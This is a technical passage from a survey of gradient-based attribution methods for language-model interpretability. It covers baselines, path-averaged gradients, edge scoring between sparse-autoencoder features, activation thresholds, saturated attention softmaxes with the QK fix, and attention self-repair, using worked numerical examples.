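The endpoint that represents the absence of a feature is often called the baseline. For whole inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. A low output isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero, and attributions relative to this picture would partly reflect the alteration. For text, they use embeddings of zero, which correspond to no real word. They argue that this works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

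For internal activations, Mueller and colleagues prefer values from a contrasting prompt because the model actually produces them, while it may never produce the values that come from constants or added noise. Hanna and Mueller accept this criticism for neurons but not for dictionary features, since a feature's strength is above zero only when the feature makes the activation differ from its average. Their argument justifies setting one feature to zero, but it's weaker for setting all the features in one place to zero together, because that leaves only the constant vector b and perhaps the error term, a combination that may never occur on real text.

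More accurate integration can't determine which baseline to use, because the exact effect is defined relative to the baseline. If the feature in the running example had a strength of 4 on the contrasting prompt, its effect would be −0.117 with a baseline of 4 and −0.878 with a baseline of zero.

The points between two natural endpoints may be unnatural, like the blended embeddings that Syed and colleagues blamed for overestimated effects. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that change inputs one at a time, because the mixed inputs may not resemble anything in the training data and may produce misleading scores.

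For a single feature, the integral equals the difference between the endpoints even if the model behaves strangely at the intermediate points. If the target rises and falls again along the way, the positive and negative slopes cancel. The only drawback is that a more irregular curve needs more points. When several features move together, the total is still correct, but the division among them depends on how the model behaves at the intermediate points. A feature can then get a large score because of a response that the model never shows on real text.

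### Curved paths and EAP-GP

The path doesn't have to be straight. For a path γ(t) between the endpoints, the score of feature i becomes

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂γᵢ × (dγᵢ/dt) dt

Completeness holds for every smooth path, straight or curved. But when several numbers change together, such as the entries of an activation vector, the path affects how the total is divided among them. For a single feature, the path makes no difference, because the feature's strength can only go up or down and any detour cancels out.

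Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, choose a path that depends on the model. They examined an edge in GPT-2 small with five straight-line points and found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They blame these saturated regions for inaccurate scores. Their method, edge attribution patching with GradPath, tries to avoid them:

1. Start at the upstream component's clean activation.
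2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the patch activation.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the activation, scale it to length one, and take a step in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat until there are five points.
5. Average the gradients of the loss at these points and multiply by the difference between the clean and patch activations.

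The reasoning behind this is doubtful if the aim is to estimate exact effects. A flat region contributes almost nothing to the true change, so its near-zero gradients belong in the average. Leaving out the flattest of the four midpoints in the running example, a = 5, moves the estimate from −0.890 to −1.169, which is impossible because an attention weight can't change by more than 1.

The procedure also differs from the path integral above because it multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference instead of weighting each gradient by the step taken at that point. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the patch activation. The scores therefore aren't guaranteed to add up to the effect of any intervention.

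Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested how well EAP-GP finds circuits on the six tasks of Hanna and colleagues, using edges between attention heads and MLP layers. With 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, its circuit for completing sentences with the right name recovered 80.1% of the model's performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for clean-end gradients. The gains were small on other tasks. For choosing a year later than a given one, the three methods reached 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%. EAP-GP also took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG on the name task (232.5 seconds instead of 49.7), partly because building the path requires its own forward and backward passes.

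Using more points sometimes made the circuits worse, whereas it normally makes a numerical integral more accurate. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the gradient shrinks near the end of the path, so scaling it up amplifies noise. Another possible reason is that every step in the update rule has length one, so adding steps makes the path longer instead of dividing the same path more finely.

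## Effects on a downstream feature and the thresholds of activation functions

Most of the estimates so far describe a feature's effect on the model's output. To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers also need to know how features affect each other, for instance which earlier features activate the California feature. The target is then the strength of a later feature, which the encoder's activation function sets to zero when the input is below a threshold. The gradient is also zero below the threshold, so the linearization point matters even when everything before the encoder is linear.

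### Scoring an edge

In symbols, Marks and colleagues score the edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d as follows:

edge score = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (patch value of u − clean value of u)

Here m is the model's output on the task. Suppose m rises by 3 for each unit of d, d rises by 0.9 for each unit of u, and patching lowers u by 2. The score is then 3 × 0.9 × (−2) = −5.4.

This is sufficient when no other node lies between the two features, as with a residual-stream feature and a feature of the MLP layer that reads from that point. An edge from one layer's residual stream to the next layer's is harder. The upstream feature can reach the downstream one directly, or by way of features in the attention and MLP layers in between, and ∂d/∂u covers all these routes. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract the product of the two slopes along the route through each intermediate node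 h:

direct slope = ∂d/∂u − Σ (∂d/∂h × ∂h/∂u)

If u raises an attention feature by 0.5 per unit, and that feature raises d by 0.8 per unit, this route accounts for 0.4 of the total slope of 0.9. The direct slope is the remaining 0.5, which gives an edge score of −3 instead of −5.4.

The sum has to include the error terms for the subtraction to be complete. A small change in u changes the attention layer's whole output vector. Part of that change appears in the active features, and the rest appears in the error term ε. Subtracting only the routes through features would wrongly attribute the effect through ε to the direct edge.

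An error term is a vector, so computing the slope of each entry separately would take one backward pass per entry. Marks and colleagues need only two passes. The first gives the gradient of the output with respect to the error term. They treat this gradient as constant and take its dot product with the error term, which gives a single number. A second backward pass from that number gives the combined slope with respect to every upstream node.

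These formulas score edges with gradients at the clean end of the path, although the experiments score features with gradients averaged along the path. In the first MLP layer, averaging raises a feature's score, but its edges are still underestimated. The feature can then pass the threshold for inclusion in the circuit (0.1 in several of the published circuits) while its edges fall below theirs (0.01), so a missing edge in a circuit diagram is only weak evidence that two features are unconnected.

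### Keeping the gradients exact

Marks and colleagues hold ε constant with a stop-gradient, but this causes a problem for features in earlier layers. The gradient can then reach those layers only through the SAE's encoder, so it omits everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. The earlier features would get the slopes of a different model, in which the unexplained part of the activation never responds to them.

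Their solution is a pass-through gradient. When the backward pass reaches the SAE, they copy the gradient at the SAE's output to its input. The features keep their own gradients, and the earlier nodes get the exact gradient of the original model. An ordinary backward pass through the unmodified model, followed by a dot product with each feature's direction, would give the same values for effects on the output.

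These techniques make the gradient exact at the clean point, but they don't make that point a better place to take it. They also keep the encoder's threshold out of a feature's effect on the output, because the original model contains no encoder. The threshold matters only when the target, or a node on the path to it, is a feature.

### Making a feature the target

A circuit built from effects on the output can include a feature without showing what activates it. Marks and colleagues found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit had no edges leading to it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeated the analysis with the negative of this feature's strength as the target, so an upstream feature got a positive score if setting it to zero weakened the list feature.

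The new circuit contained plausible intermediate steps. Features in layer 0 responded to particular numbers, features in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 to increasing sequences. In a parallel chain, features for commas led to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. Other features responded to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in this dataset more than how the model counts.

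Mueller explains such gaps with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway. Similarly, an early feature can have little effect on the answer even though it drives a later feature that matters for the answer. A method that keeps only features with an effect on the output will miss the early feature.

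The evidence comes from one circuit, whose features Mueller labelled by hand. Its size is also hard to compare with the original circuit's. Both analyses kept nodes with effects above 0.4, but the effect was a change in log probability in one and a change in feature strength in the other.

### The threshold of a ReLU feature

Mueller's target was the list feature's strength after the ReLU. This target works on texts where the feature is active, but it can fail when a patch moves the feature across its threshold. The feature's strength is ReLU(z), where z is the encoder's value before the ReLU.

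Suppose patching an upstream feature lowers z from 1 to −3. The downstream feature's strength falls from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. The slope at the clean end is 1, and multiplying it by the change in z gives an estimate of −4, which is impossible because the strength can't fall below 0. The slope at the patch end is 0, so the estimate there is 0. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first quarter and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore ¼, which gives an estimate of ¼ × (−4) = −1 and matches the true change.

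| Change in z | True change in strength | Clean-end estimate | Patch-end estimate | Exact path average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 to −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −3 to −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the most troublesome because the clean-end gradient doesn't show that the patch would switch the feature on. Only a tiny fraction of features are active on any given token. For all the others, the gradient with respect to every upstream feature is zero, whether or not a patch would activate them. Transcoder features have the same problem because their encoders also have thresholds.

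Suppose a plural feature is off for the clean prompt, "The teacher", and on for "The teachers". The gradient on the clean prompt can estimate the feature's effect on the output, because the output has a slope along the feature's direction even when the feature's strength is zero. But the feature is below its activation threshold on that prompt, so its own slope with respect to anything upstream is zero, and the formula of Marks and colleagues gives every edge into it a score of zero. The feature can therefore rank among the most important in a circuit and have no apparent inputs. Swapping the prompts would reveal its inputs, but the estimate would then describe switching the feature off rather than on.

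Path averages solve the problem only if the points are close enough together. For the patch from 1 to −3, the ten points used by Marks and colleagues give an estimate of −0.8, because z is positive at two of them. If z falls from 0.3 to −3.7, it is negative at all ten points, so the estimate is 0 instead of −0.3. The estimate can therefore miss a weakly active feature turning off completely.

The estimate also depends on which other features change along the path. Suppose that three upstream features each add 2 to z and a constant subtracts 5, so that z = 1. Removing any one of them lowers z to −1 and switches the downstream feature off, a change of −1. If all three shrink to zero together, z crosses the threshold after a sixth of the path, and each feature gets a score of −⅓. Sharing a path therefore makes the estimate three times too small here, whereas it made the estimate almost four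 times too large in the attention example.

### Measuring before the threshold

Using z itself as the target avoids the flat part. The encoder computes z as a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries plus a constant, so this step adds no error to a gradient estimate. Inactive features also have nonzero slopes, so a researcher can see what could activate them.

The drawback is that z can change a lot without changing the feature's strength. In all four rows of the table, z changes by 4, but in the last row the feature is off both before and after the patch. Most features are below their thresholds on most tokens, so a ranking by changes in z would include many links that never affect the feature's strength.

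One can get the benefits of both targets by estimating the change in z with a gradient and then applying the ReLU exactly:

estimated change in strength = ReLU(z + estimated change in z) − ReLU(z)

This gives the right answer in every row and requires only the clean value of z, which the encoder computes anyway. The result can replace the last two factors in the edge score. Any attention or MLP layers between the two features can still make the estimated change in z wrong, and when z is near the threshold, a small error in that estimate can change whether the feature counts as on or off.

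### Edges defined by a path average

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) define edges with integrated gradients in *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their features are new axes for each layer's activation space, rather than dictionary features. They use no more axes than the space has dimensions, and choose them with the aim that each feature affects only a few features in the next layer. The edge score on one input is the upstream feature's clean value times the downstream feature's average slope with respect to it, as all the upstream features are scaled together from zero to their clean values. To combine scores across inputs, they take the root mean square, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel.

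They also treat each bias (the constant a layer adds) as a weight on an extra constant input, so every layer returns zero when its input is zero. By completeness, the scores of all edges into a downstream feature on a given input then add up to that feature's value.

For ReLU layers, Bushnaq and colleagues take one gradient at the clean end of the path instead of averaging. This gives the same result because shrinking all the inputs by the same factor shrinks z by that factor without changing its sign, so the slope stays constant along the path. They found that the shortcut is also a good approximation for the GELU, which is the smooth, ReLU-like function that GPT-2 uses.

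However, the path average therefore has the same fault as the clean-end gradient. Suppose that z = 2u − 3 and u = 2, so z = 1. Removing u alone lowers z to −3, which lowers the strength from 1 to 0. On the path that Bushnaq and colleagues use, the constant input shrinks along with u, so z falls only to 0 and doesn't cross the threshold. The score of u is 2 × 2 = 4, and the constant's score is −3. The scores correctly add up to 1, but the score of u is four times its exact effect.

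In a small image classifier, the method gave sparser connections than principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing axes. It brought little improvement in GPT-2 small, where Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the edges while raising the model's loss by less than 0.1. They could remove nearly as many with principal components. This test removes many edges at once, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of individual scores. The small improvement may be due to the choice of features rather than the edge formula.

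### Jumps that gradients cannot detect

Some SAEs use a JumpReLU instead of a ReLU. A JumpReLU returns its input z if z is above a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. With θ = 1, an input of 1.01 gives a strength of 1.01, while an input of 0.99 gives zero.

| Change in z, with θ = 1 | True change in strength | Clean-end estimate | Integral of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
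| 3 to −3 | −3 | −6 | −2 |
| 3 to 0.5 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 1.2 to 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

When z falls from 3 to 0, the clean-end gradient happens to give the exact answer. The active part of the curve is a straight line that would pass through zero if extended, so the estimate is right when z lands exactly on zero and wrong when it lands anywhere else below the threshold. The integral is wrong in every row. It includes the decline from 3 to 1 but not the sudden drop from 1 to 0, so its error equals θ whenever the path crosses the threshold. This error is most of the effect when the feature is just above its threshold.

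A path average does not capture the jump, even with many points, some of them very close to the threshold on either side. The slope is 1 just above the threshold and 0 just below it, however close the points are, so none of the gradients reflect the jump. With a curve that is steep but continuous, adding points would eventually place some on the steep part, and the average would include its large slope.

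The function ReLU(z − 1) has the same slope as this JumpReLU everywhere except at the threshold, where neither has a derivative. But as z falls from 3 to 0, the ReLU's value falls by 2 and the JumpReLU's by 3. Any average of the gradients at other points is the same for both functions, so it cannot be right for both. The remedy is again to estimate the change in z and apply the exact activation function to the values of z before and after the change.

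The jump doesn't affect estimates of a feature's effect on the output, provided that the error term ε can change too. If a feature drops from 1 to 0 when z crosses the threshold, ε makes up the difference and the activation vector changes smoothly. Zhang and Wang's accurate results for features in GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Their SAEs used JumpReLUs, but they changed feature strengths directly and measured the model's output, so no estimate passed through an encoder.

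### Top-k features

A top-k SAE keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. The threshold is therefore the smallest value kept, and it moves when other features change.

Suppose k = 2 and three features have values of 5, 3 and 2.9. The SAE keeps the first two. If a patch lowers the second value by 0.2, the third feature takes its place. The clean-end gradient predicts changes of −0.2 for the second feature and 0 for the third, but the true changes are −3 and +2.9. Near a tie, the gradient can be badly wrong even when the patch changes a value only very slightly.

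Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often this matters. They trained one top-k SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and added a penalty on the slopes between the two sets of features so that each output feature would depend on few input features. A full Jacobian between two sets of 32,000 features would have about a billion entries per token. With k = 32, only the slopes between active features can differ from zero, which leaves 1,024 entries. Farnik and colleagues compute them all with one formula:

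J = E W₂ D W₁ V

The columns of V are the directions of the active upstream features, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, and E contains the encoder's weights for the active downstream features. D contains the slope of the activation function at each neuron, so it is the only factor that varies with the linearization point as long as the same features stay active.

*SCALAR* (2025) extends this formula to an MLP block with a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. The Jacobian then splits into an MLP term and a skip-connection term. The skip-connection term is the dot product of the downstream feature's encoder weights and the upstream feature's direction. This term is the same at every linearization point, so part of the slope between features in neighbouring residual streams is exact until a feature enters or leaves the top k.

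Farnik and colleagues lowered the strength of one input feature by 1 and measured the change in an output feature. In a layer of Pythia-410M, the size of the slope closely matched the size of the change in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. When they varied the input feature over a wider range, 88% of 10,000 relationships were linear, 10% resembled a JumpReLU, and 2% were neither.

Most of the failures came from the threshold. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 2.1% of pairs formed a cluster with a slope near zero but a large change, and another 0.4% were outliers. Farnik and colleagues found that in both groups the input feature was typically close to the point where the curve jumps, so lowering it by 1 switched the output feature off. The MLP layer itself was close to linear for changes in a single feature, even though its neurons have curved activation functions.

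This is the most direct evidence on effects between dictionary features, and it is encouraging, but 97.7% probably overstates how reliable slopes are for the links that matter. The training penalty pushes most slopes towards zero, and a pair with no slope and no change counts as a success. If only a tenth of the pairs changed appreciably and all the failures were among them, the slope would be wrong for nearly a quarter of those pairs. The typical strength of an input feature was 2.5, so removing a feature completely would often be a larger change than the one tested and would cross more thresholds. The sample also included only pairs in which both features were already active, so it leaves out downstream features that a patch would switch on.

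For a single MLP layer, exact measurements take little compute. Lowering one input feature and re-running the layer and the second encoder gives the true change in every output feature, including any that become active. Repeating this for each of the 32 active input features fills the whole table of effects. Gradients save more compute when there are few downstream targets and many upstream features, or when the targets and features are many layers apart.

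### Neurons before and after the activation function

MLP neurons provide a larger test of how much error one activation function adds. Zhang and Wang found a gap in Pythia-410M between patching a neuron before and after this function, and the same gap appears in the larger Pythia-2.8B.

| Model | Median error before the activation function | Median error after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32.8% | – |
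| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% |

Since the rest of the network is the same in both cases, most of the typical error seems to come from the neuron's own activation function.

Zhang and Wang draw a different conclusion. They attribute most of the error to the layers after the neuron, because the curvature of its activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the output (0.04). But this comparison leaves out a factor. If the activation function f turns the input z into a = f(z), and M(a) is the output, the chain rule gives

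d²M/dz² = M′(a) f″(z) + M″(a) f′(z)²

The first term multiplies the neuron's own curvature, f″(z), by M′(a), the output's sensitivity to that neuron. This sensitivity can vary enormously between neurons, so the correlation could be low even if the first term caused nearly all the error.

These percentages don't carry over directly to dictionary features, because the neurons had smooth GELUs, whereas an SAE's encoder has a kink or a jump. A correction for curvature removed 56% to 67% of the error for neurons patched before the GELU. It can't correct the estimate of −4 in the ReLU example, because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its threshold.

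## Saturated attention softmaxes

Like an activation function, an attention softmax has flat parts, where a position gets almost all or almost none of a head's attention. A feature can influence a head through the values, which are the information the head copies from each position, or through the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. In the flat parts, the gradient through the queries and keys is close to zero, so it misses the feature's influence through them.

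### Why the slope vanishes

Take one head and one query, and write sᵢ for the score of position i. The attention weight on position t is

wₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(sₜ) + R), where R is the sum of exp(sᵢ) over all other positions

If only the key at position t changes, R stays constant. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(sₜ) turns the softmax into a sigmoid:

wₜ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a = sₜ − log R

This is the curve from the running example, and a is the score advantage. Its derivative is

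dwₜ/da = wₜ(1 − wₜ)

The slope of an attention weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w). It peaks at 0.25, when the weight is one half, and is small when the weight is near 0 or 1. At weights of 0.9975 and 0.0025, for example, the slope is about 0.0025. The chain rule multiplies the gradient through the score by this slope, so a feature that works only by changing the score gets an estimate near zero at the clean point, even if the model's answer depends heavily on where the head attends.

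In long prompts, most positions have attention weights near zero, where the softmax is nearly flat. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions, each gets a weight of 0.001. A feature that raised one position's score by 7 would increase that position's weight to about 0.52, but the gradient at the clean end predicts an increase of only 0.007.

Changing the query changes all the scores at once, so the softmax no longer reduces to one sigmoid. The slope of one position's weight with respect to another position's score is −wᵢwⱼ. When one weight is close to one and the rest are close to zero, all these slopes are close to zero, so features that act through the query have the same problem.

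### False negatives in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia-12B. Their original prompt gave the city Barcelona and asked for its country, and the contrasting prompt gave Beijing. They measured the exact effect of patching each attention head's query, key, value and output at each position, and compared the true ranking with the ranking from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many vectors with large effects far too low, especially keys and queries. Patching many of these keys and queries caused a large change in at least one attention weight.

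A large change in attention can occur without saturation. If a weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the softmax's slope hardly varies, and the clean-end gradient is off by only about 11%. Stronger evidence of saturation comes from a correction that computes the softmax exactly and leaves the rest of the estimate unchanged. This correction greatly reduced the number of false negatives and accounted for most of the total improvement. The rest came from GradDrop, a separate correction for effects that cancel.

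The plot covers one pair of prompts and compares rankings, so it doesn't show how far off the estimated effect sizes were. It also covers whole keys and queries rather than individual features. Replacing a whole key usually changes an attention score more than removing one dictionary feature does, so saturation may cause fewer false negatives among features.

Kramár and colleagues also tested smaller Pythia models and 120 pairs of prompts about names. For attention across many prompt pairs, they recommend correcting the softmax but leaving out GradDrop. On the name prompts, combining both corrections worked notably worse when they inserted values from the original prompt into the contrasting run than when they did the reverse. This difference remains unexplained, but the softmax correction is exact in either direction, so the problem probably comes from another part of the model.

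### Recomputing the softmax for queries

Kramár and colleagues call their correction the QK fix, after the usual letters for queries and keys. It resembles the remedy for ReLU features, which applies the activation function exactly instead of using its slope. For queries it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and make a backward pass to get gᵢ, the slope of the target with respect to the weight on each position i.
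3. Combine the patched query with the original keys and take the softmax. This gives the patched weights wᵢ′.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its slope and add up the results:

estimated effect = Σᵢ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ) × gᵢ

Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 0 and 0, and patching the query changes them to 0, 4 and 0. The head's attention then jumps from position 1 to position 2.

| Position | Clean weight | Patched weight | True change | Change predicted by the clean-end gradient |
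|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | 0.018 | −0.947 | −0.205 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.067 |

If the slopes of the target are 2, −1 and 0, the QK fix gives an effect of −2.84, and attribution patching gives −0.55.

### Recomputing the softmax for keys

Keys are harder because every later position compares its own query with them. Patching one key therefore changes one score in many different softmaxes. For each query at or after position t:

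1. Compute the new score from the original query and the patched key, and add the change in score to a.
2. Apply the sigmoid to the new a, which gives the patched weight wₜ′.
3. Scale the other weights by (1 − wₜ′)/(1 − wₜ). Their scores haven't changed, so they keep their proportions and share whatever attention is left.
4. Multiply all the changes in weight by their slopes and add them up.

The last two steps simplify to one product:

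contribution of this query = (wₜ′ − wₜ) × (gₜ − ḡ)

Here ḡ is the average slope over the other positions, weighted by their clean attention weights. The estimate for the key is the sum of these contributions over all queries. The factor gₜ − ḡ measures how much it matters whether the head attends to position t or elsewhere. It is zero if the other positions supply the same information, as happens in the attention self-repair described in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025).

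In the running example, the QK fix gives the full change in attention weight, −0.878, while the clean-end gradient gives −0.020. If gₜ − ḡ is 2, the estimated effect on the target is −1.76 instead of −0.04.

Doing this directly for all keys takes computation that grows with T³, where T is the prompt's length. There are T keys, each affects up to T queries, and each query's softmax covers up to T positions. With the formula above, the weighted average of the slopes has to be computed only once per query, so each key-query pair needs a fixed number of operations and the total grows with T². For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this reduces roughly a billion operations per head to roughly a million.

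Kramár and colleagues estimate that correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Correcting the queries takes about as much as the attention part of one forward pass, and correcting the keys takes no more than that. A full forward pass also includes the MLP layers.

Saturation can also cause a numerical error in computing a. The simplest formula is a = log(wₜ/(1 − wₜ)), but a computer may round a weight very close to one to exactly one, which makes the denominator zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this for the position with the highest score by computing a from the scores instead of the weights.

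### What remains linearized

A head's output is the sum of the values multiplied by their attention weights. With the values held constant, the output is linear in the weights, so the QK fix is exact up to the head's output. Everything after that, including later MLP layers, attention heads and the final logits, still relies on one gradient at the clean point. If the effect must pass through the scores of another saturated head, gₜ − ḡ is close to zero, and multiplying it by the correct −0.878 still gives almost zero.

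Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to later layers. They compared attribution patching with their own version of Kramár and colleagues' full method. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, their version reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%.

This comparison provides little evidence about the QK fix. Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, which come after each head's softmax, so the fix had nothing to recompute. They also describe their version as linearizing the softmax in the backward pass, whereas the QK fix replaces the linear approximation with an exact calculation. Their conclusion about later layers is compatible with the Pythia-12B results, because the nearest nonlinearity can be the main source of error for a key or query, but all the error for a head's output must come from later parts of the model.

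### Adapting the fix to dictionary features

A key belongs to one head. A dictionary feature in the residual stream adds its direction to a vector that every head in every later layer can read, and it may change the query, key and value at its position in each of them. An adapted fix would have to do the following for each later head:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the head's query weights and key weights. This shows how much the query and the key change per unit of the feature's strength.
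2. Find the change in every affected score. The key matters for all queries from this position onwards, and the query matters for all keys up to this position. When the position attends to itself, the query and key change together, so the change in score also includes the product of the two changes.
3. Recompute the attention weights and multiply their changes by the gradients on those weights.
4. Estimate the effect through the value separately, using the patched attention weights where both the weights and the value change.

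To avoid counting any route twice, the sum over heads should include only the feature's direct effect on each head, estimated with the layers in between held constant. The gradient on the head's attention weights already includes all later effects. Adding the direct effects on the MLP layers and the final logits then counts every route once, at the first component it enters. If the target is a downstream feature, the gradients should be taken from its encoder's value before the threshold.

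Kramár and colleagues worked out the closest existing version, for edges from heads, neurons and MLP layers into keys and queries. By their formula, computing the softmax exactly takes about 50 times as many multiplications per edge as plain attribution patching for a prompt of 100 tokens, and about 140 times as many for 1,024 tokens, in a model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions and whose keys have 128. They report how much computation this version needs but not how accurate it is, and they excluded sparse autoencoders from their experiments.

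For features, this correction takes a lot of computation, but not a prohibitive amount. With 300 active features on each of 1,024 tokens, correcting the effects of one layer's features on a later layer with 40 heads means recomputing about 12.6 billion attention weights. This is 600 times as many as that layer computes in a normal run, because each of the 300 features per token can act through both the query and the key. Patching the same features exactly would take about 307,000 complete forward passes.

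The calculation also has to account for the normalization step before each head, which rescales the activation vector. The four steps above treat the scale as constant, which is a reasonable approximation if one feature makes up only a small part of the vector.

### The dispute over whether saturation matters

Commenters on LessWrong have disagreed about how serious the problem is in practice. One discussion was about the post *attribution based parameter decomposition*, which describes a method that splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components and uses gradients to estimate which components matter for each input. One commenter objected that gradients predictably fail when a softmax is saturated, and that this hides whatever the network has learned to do reliably, which is presumably some of its most important structure.

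Another commenter had found that gradient scores, especially path-averaged ones, nearly matched the effects of removing each component. The method's developers had also seen little difference in early tests, mostly on a small model built by hand, but they expected plain gradients to be insufficient for larger models or other architectures. The critic didn't know how often saturation causes trouble in current language models.

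The evidence for close agreement was a plot for Mamba, a type of language model without softmax attention, so it can't show that saturation is harmless. The commenter did report similar results for transformers. But even when agreement is close overall, there can be serious errors for a few components, such as the keys that determine where a head attends.

The objection about reliable behaviour also depends on the choice of patch value. If a head always attends to the previous word, two prompts with the same layout may give it the same attention pattern, and patching between them correctly shows no effect through attention. A near-zero gradient would be an error only if the patch broke the pattern by zeroing the features responsible for it.

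The other discussion was about the Local Interaction Basis, Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which uses path-averaged gradients to connect features. The method found no interpretable features in language models, and a commenter wondered whether saturated softmaxes were the reason. Someone replied that this was unlikely because gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. They suggested instead that the method failed because models represent more features than their activation spaces have dimensions.

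That is a reasonable argument about why the method failed, but it doesn't show that clean-end gradients are accurate. It compares two gradient methods with each other, not with exact effects. A basis that doesn't match the model's features could give uninterpretable results even if every effect were measured perfectly.

The reply also pointed out that a saturated softmax is insensitive to small changes. If two parts of a model are always connected through a saturated softmax, they can exchange at most one bit, roughly whether to attend or not, though that bit may be very important. On the sigmoid, the gradients at a = 6 and a = −6 are accurate for small changes but miss nearly all of the change between the two states.

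Whether saturation matters for a dictionary feature therefore depends on how much of the score advantage comes from that feature. Suppose eight features each contribute 1 to the score, and the advantage starts at 6. Removing one of them lowers the attention weight by only 0.004. The clean-end gradient predicts a drop of 0.0025, so the relative error is large but harmless for most purposes. If a single feature contributes all 8, removing it has the same large effect as in the running example, and attribution patching misses nearly all of it.

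The accurate estimates for SAE features in GPT-2 small are consistent with many features each contributing part of the effect. But that test measured each feature's total effect on the output through all routes, so it could have included a few features that mainly change where heads attend and whose effects were badly underestimated. Changes along a single direction can have large effects through attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* studied directions trained to make the model give a different answer. Patching one of them inside the network often changed the output more than patching the whole activation vector, and most of the excess came from changes in where later heads attended. But those directions were trained to have large effects, so they don't show how often ordinary dictionary features behave this way.

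A researcher can check for the problem without estimating any effect on the output, because the first two steps of the adapted fix give the change in attention score that each feature would cause. If that change would remove most of a head's score advantage, or raise an ignored position's score close to the others, the clean-end gradient for that feature is unreliable.

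## Redundancy, products, normalisation and cancelling effects

A gradient can mislead even where no function is saturated. This can happen when two positions carry the same information, so either can replace the other, or when the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same feature. It can also happen when a normalisation step rescales everything else after one part changes, or when a component's effects along different routes nearly cancel. Taking the gradient at a better point reduces the errors from products and normalisation. It doesn't help with redundancy, and it helps with cancellation only if the new estimate is very accurate.

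### Attention self-repair

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If a researcher suppresses only the first position's score, the softmax moves the weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The same happens in reverse if only the second score is suppressed. If the researcher suppresses both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0, so the joint effect is −1 even though each single effect is zero. Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

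The gradient is also zero. Write sⱼ for the score of position j, wⱼ for its weight, and gⱼ for the slope of the target M with respect to that weight. The softmax slopes are again wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) for the position's own weight and −wₖwⱼ for every other weight, so the chain rule gives

dM/dsⱼ = gⱼwⱼ(1 − wⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖwₖwⱼ

The weights add up to one, so 1 − wⱼ is the sum of the other weights, and the formula simplifies to

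dM/dsⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, the second position has all the remaining weight, and its slope g equals the first position's, so their difference and the whole expression are both zero. The softmax isn't saturated here, because it is steepest at a weight of 0.5.

Edin and colleagues prove a general version. Choose a small threshold τ, and suppose that g is the same at every position with a weight above τ. For each of these positions,

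|dM/dsⱼ| ≤ τ wⱼ Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|

where the sum covers the positions with weights of τ or less. The smaller the threshold for which the condition holds, the closer the gradient is to zero.

Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, so take scores of 6, 6 and 0, which give weights of about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001. With the same values as before, lowering scores from 6 to −2 has the following effects on the output:

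| Scores lowered | True change | Clean-end estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The first | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| The first and second together | −0.786 | −0.010 |

For the first score alone, the estimate is several times the true effect, but both are tiny. Averaging gradients along the path or recomputing the softmax exactly would give −0.001. No linearization point should give a large estimate here, because changing one score has little effect. A shared path would again give each score half of the joint effect, −0.393.

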